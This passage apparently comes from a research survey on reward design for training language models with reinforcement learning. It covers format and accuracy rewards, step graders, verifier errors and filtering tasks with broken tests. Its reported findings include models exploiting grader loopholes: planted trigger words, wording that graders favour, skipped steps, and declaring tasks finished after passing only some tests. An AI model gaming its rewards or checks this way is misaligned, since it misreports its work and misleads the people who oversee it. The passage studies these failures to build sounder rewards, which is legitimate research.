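| Four wrong answers, bad format | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the only right answer in a group is badly formatted, adding equal rewards for format and accuracy reinforces each neat wrong answer as strongly as the right one. Multiplying the rewards avoids this, but the model then learns nothing from the group. Giving accuracy more weight in the sum is a compromise. Once every output has the right format, adding and multiplying produce the same advantages, because the constant format bonus cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. A short period of format training before switching to multiplication could therefore prevent much of the lost learning.

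*Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for Indian entrance examinations, beginning with 300 steps of format training, and multiplies the correctness score by a format score. The format score depends on the length of the explanation after the reasoning and on its share of the whole output. A right answer with a 300-character explanation after 2,700 characters of reasoning scores only 0.27, and one with fewer than 100 characters of explanation scores zero, however clear the explanation is.

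Multiplication is also only as strict as the accuracy check. Rastogi and colleagues accept numerical answers within 1% of the stored answer. That tolerance makes sense for physics problems with rounded constants, but it would give full marks to the rounding rule's 62,998.

Another 2026 system uses multiplication to control credit for intermediate steps. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models on questions with images and compare each step's result with a stored solution. With every term between 0 and 1, the reward is

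$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,S\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

Here $F$ is 1 for the right format and $C$ is 1 for a right final answer. $S$ is the share of the model's steps whose results match the stored results, and $K$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. Because $C$ multiplies the step credit, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10. Without that multiplication, a wrong answer with four of five steps matching could earn 0.79, while a right answer with no matching steps would earn 0.35.

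The gate doesn't help with valid solutions that use a different method from the stored one. Suppose the stored solution to 48 × 39 uses long multiplication, with the results 432, 1440 and 1872. A model that calculates 48 × 40 = 1920 and subtracts 48 to get 1872 matches on one of its two steps and earns 0.78, compared with 1.21 for long multiplication. If half of the group uses each method, the subtraction solutions get a negative advantage even though they are valid. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions may receive incomplete credit.

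The formula also has a loophole. A response with the single step "1872" would earn the full 1.21, because $S$ is a share of only the steps that the model wrote. Ding and colleagues saw a model exploit a similar weakness by skipping the steps where its confidence was low.

A strict reward can also look worse than it is if training stops early. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares an exact-match reward with partial credit based on $F_1$, with and without a bonus for format. Partial credit with the format bonus did best in the two shorter runs. The exact-match reward improved late only in the longest run, at 310 steps, where partial credit without the format bonus still reached the highest score, 0.352. But that version collapsed for about 60 steps in another run, so partial credit was not reliably better.

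### Grading the steps

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that grading only final answers produced about as many right answers as grading the steps, and needed fewer labels. But sound reasoning required grading the steps or using a learned model that imitated such grading. The best results reduced the error rate on final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

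Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did find that grading each step improved final answers. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and used them to train a model that scores solutions. For each of a set of competition problems, the model picked the best of 1,860 solutions, and its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The figure was 72.4% for a model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

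These labels are expensive and still imperfect. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, reports that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset are wrong. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. Using them as a reward is riskier, because the scorer's mistakes then affect which solutions the model learns to produce.

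Later experiments confirm that risk. *Checking the Checkers* describes one in which researchers used GRPO to train a model against a grader that scored its reasoning steps. When they rephrased the responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. The model had apparently learned wording that the grader scored highly, on top of any improvement in its reasoning. In another experiment, using a step grader's score as the reward for the whole output cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 71% to 31%. Using the grader only when every sample had failed avoided the problem.

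Simple rules can replace a learned grader for some habits, but a habit that correlates with success may not cause it. Yao and colleagues found two habits that predicted whether their terminal model would solve a task: checking the result before finishing, and avoiding repeated commands. They then rewarded checking in one run and penalised repetition in another. Both habits changed as intended, but only the penalty noticeably helped the model solve more tasks.

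When a command and its output both closely resembled those of an earlier turn, the penalty subtracted 0.05 from the advantage of every token in the repeated turn. This needs very little computation and no human labels, but it could also penalize legitimate repetition, such as rerunning a test to see whether a failure is random.

Other step rewards described earlier, such as Mang and colleagues' checklists and Yu and colleagues' bonus for reasoning that affects the answer, need a judge model or extra computation for each response.

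### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors are random, they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

On MATH-500, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, so $J$, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its $J$ is about 0.50. In theory, the model being trained still learns as long as $J$ is above zero, but more slowly than it would with a perfect checker.

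The formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, but accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. In a programming experiment with $J$ fixed at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. The difference between the two kinds of error is small, and it was measured with random errors, which a model cannot learn to cause.

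The damage is far greater when a model can trigger the verifier's error. Egashira and colleagues, whose work *Checking the Checkers* summarises, made a verifier accept any answer that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, presumably because solving the problem earned more reward. The harm depended on the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start of training. The same product determines growth in Shang and colleagues' equations.

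Rejecting correct answers mostly deprives the model of learning signal. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, and these usually differed from the expected answer in language, format or notation. Models can also adapt when a grader consistently rejects correct answers, sometimes in odd ways. For example, one model learned to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected correct answers in English.

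Making a grader reject fewer correct answers can also make it accept more wrong ones. One method uses a small model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% slower, but its developers did not report how often the small model accepted wrong answers. Producing wrong answers that the small model accepts could become a shortcut.

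Another option is to use a trusted check some of the time, though Egashira and colleagues had to use it often. Using it every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse took a check every second step, and the model still produced the trigger. The exact thresholds may not carry over, because these triggers were artificial and 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a model use a Qwen model. The ranking of the errors seems more robust, because the same kind of collapse occurred with judges whose weaknesses no one had planted.

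### Removing tasks with broken checks

In agent training, each task comes with its own tests, and many of those tests are faulty. Yao and colleagues screened TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 artificial terminal tasks, for eight kinds of problem, such as weak tests and instructions that did not match the tests, and found at least one problem in more than 60% of the tasks. They then had GPT-5.4 attempt each remaining task twice and removed those it failed both times, which left about 3,500.

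Models trained on the smaller set improved more than models trained on the full collection. Averaged over sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gain from reward training was 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. The comparison is imperfect because the results for the full collection came from its creators' report and the training setups differed slightly. The screening also removed very hard tasks, not just faulty ones, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better tests.

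The second filter discards good tasks too. If GPT-5.4 solves a sound but difficult task 30% of the time, it fails both attempts 49% of the time. A trainer who wants to push a model beyond GPT-5.4 would lose some of the most useful tasks. Running a strong model on thousands of tasks also adds to the cost, although the trainer pays only once for each collection.

Repairing faulty tests would keep more of the material, but model-written repairs are unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which 61.9% of such repairs were defective and rejected the known correct solution. Repairing only the worst cases may be more practical. In Zhang's study of short Python tasks, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half the credit given to wrong programs.

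Besides cleaner tests, training a model on more varied worked examples beforehand can help discourage shortcuts. In an earlier run on unfiltered tasks, Yao and colleagues gave half of the reward for the share of tests passed and the other half for passing all of them. The model learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished. Its scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on other benchmarks. When the researchers used the same tasks and reward with a model that had first studied a much wider range of worked examples, its scores on those benchmarks improved. They think the broader preparation made honest solutions easier to reach, so the model had less to gain from stopping early. That preparation required 78,000 worked examples, compared with about 13,600 for the model that learned to stop early.
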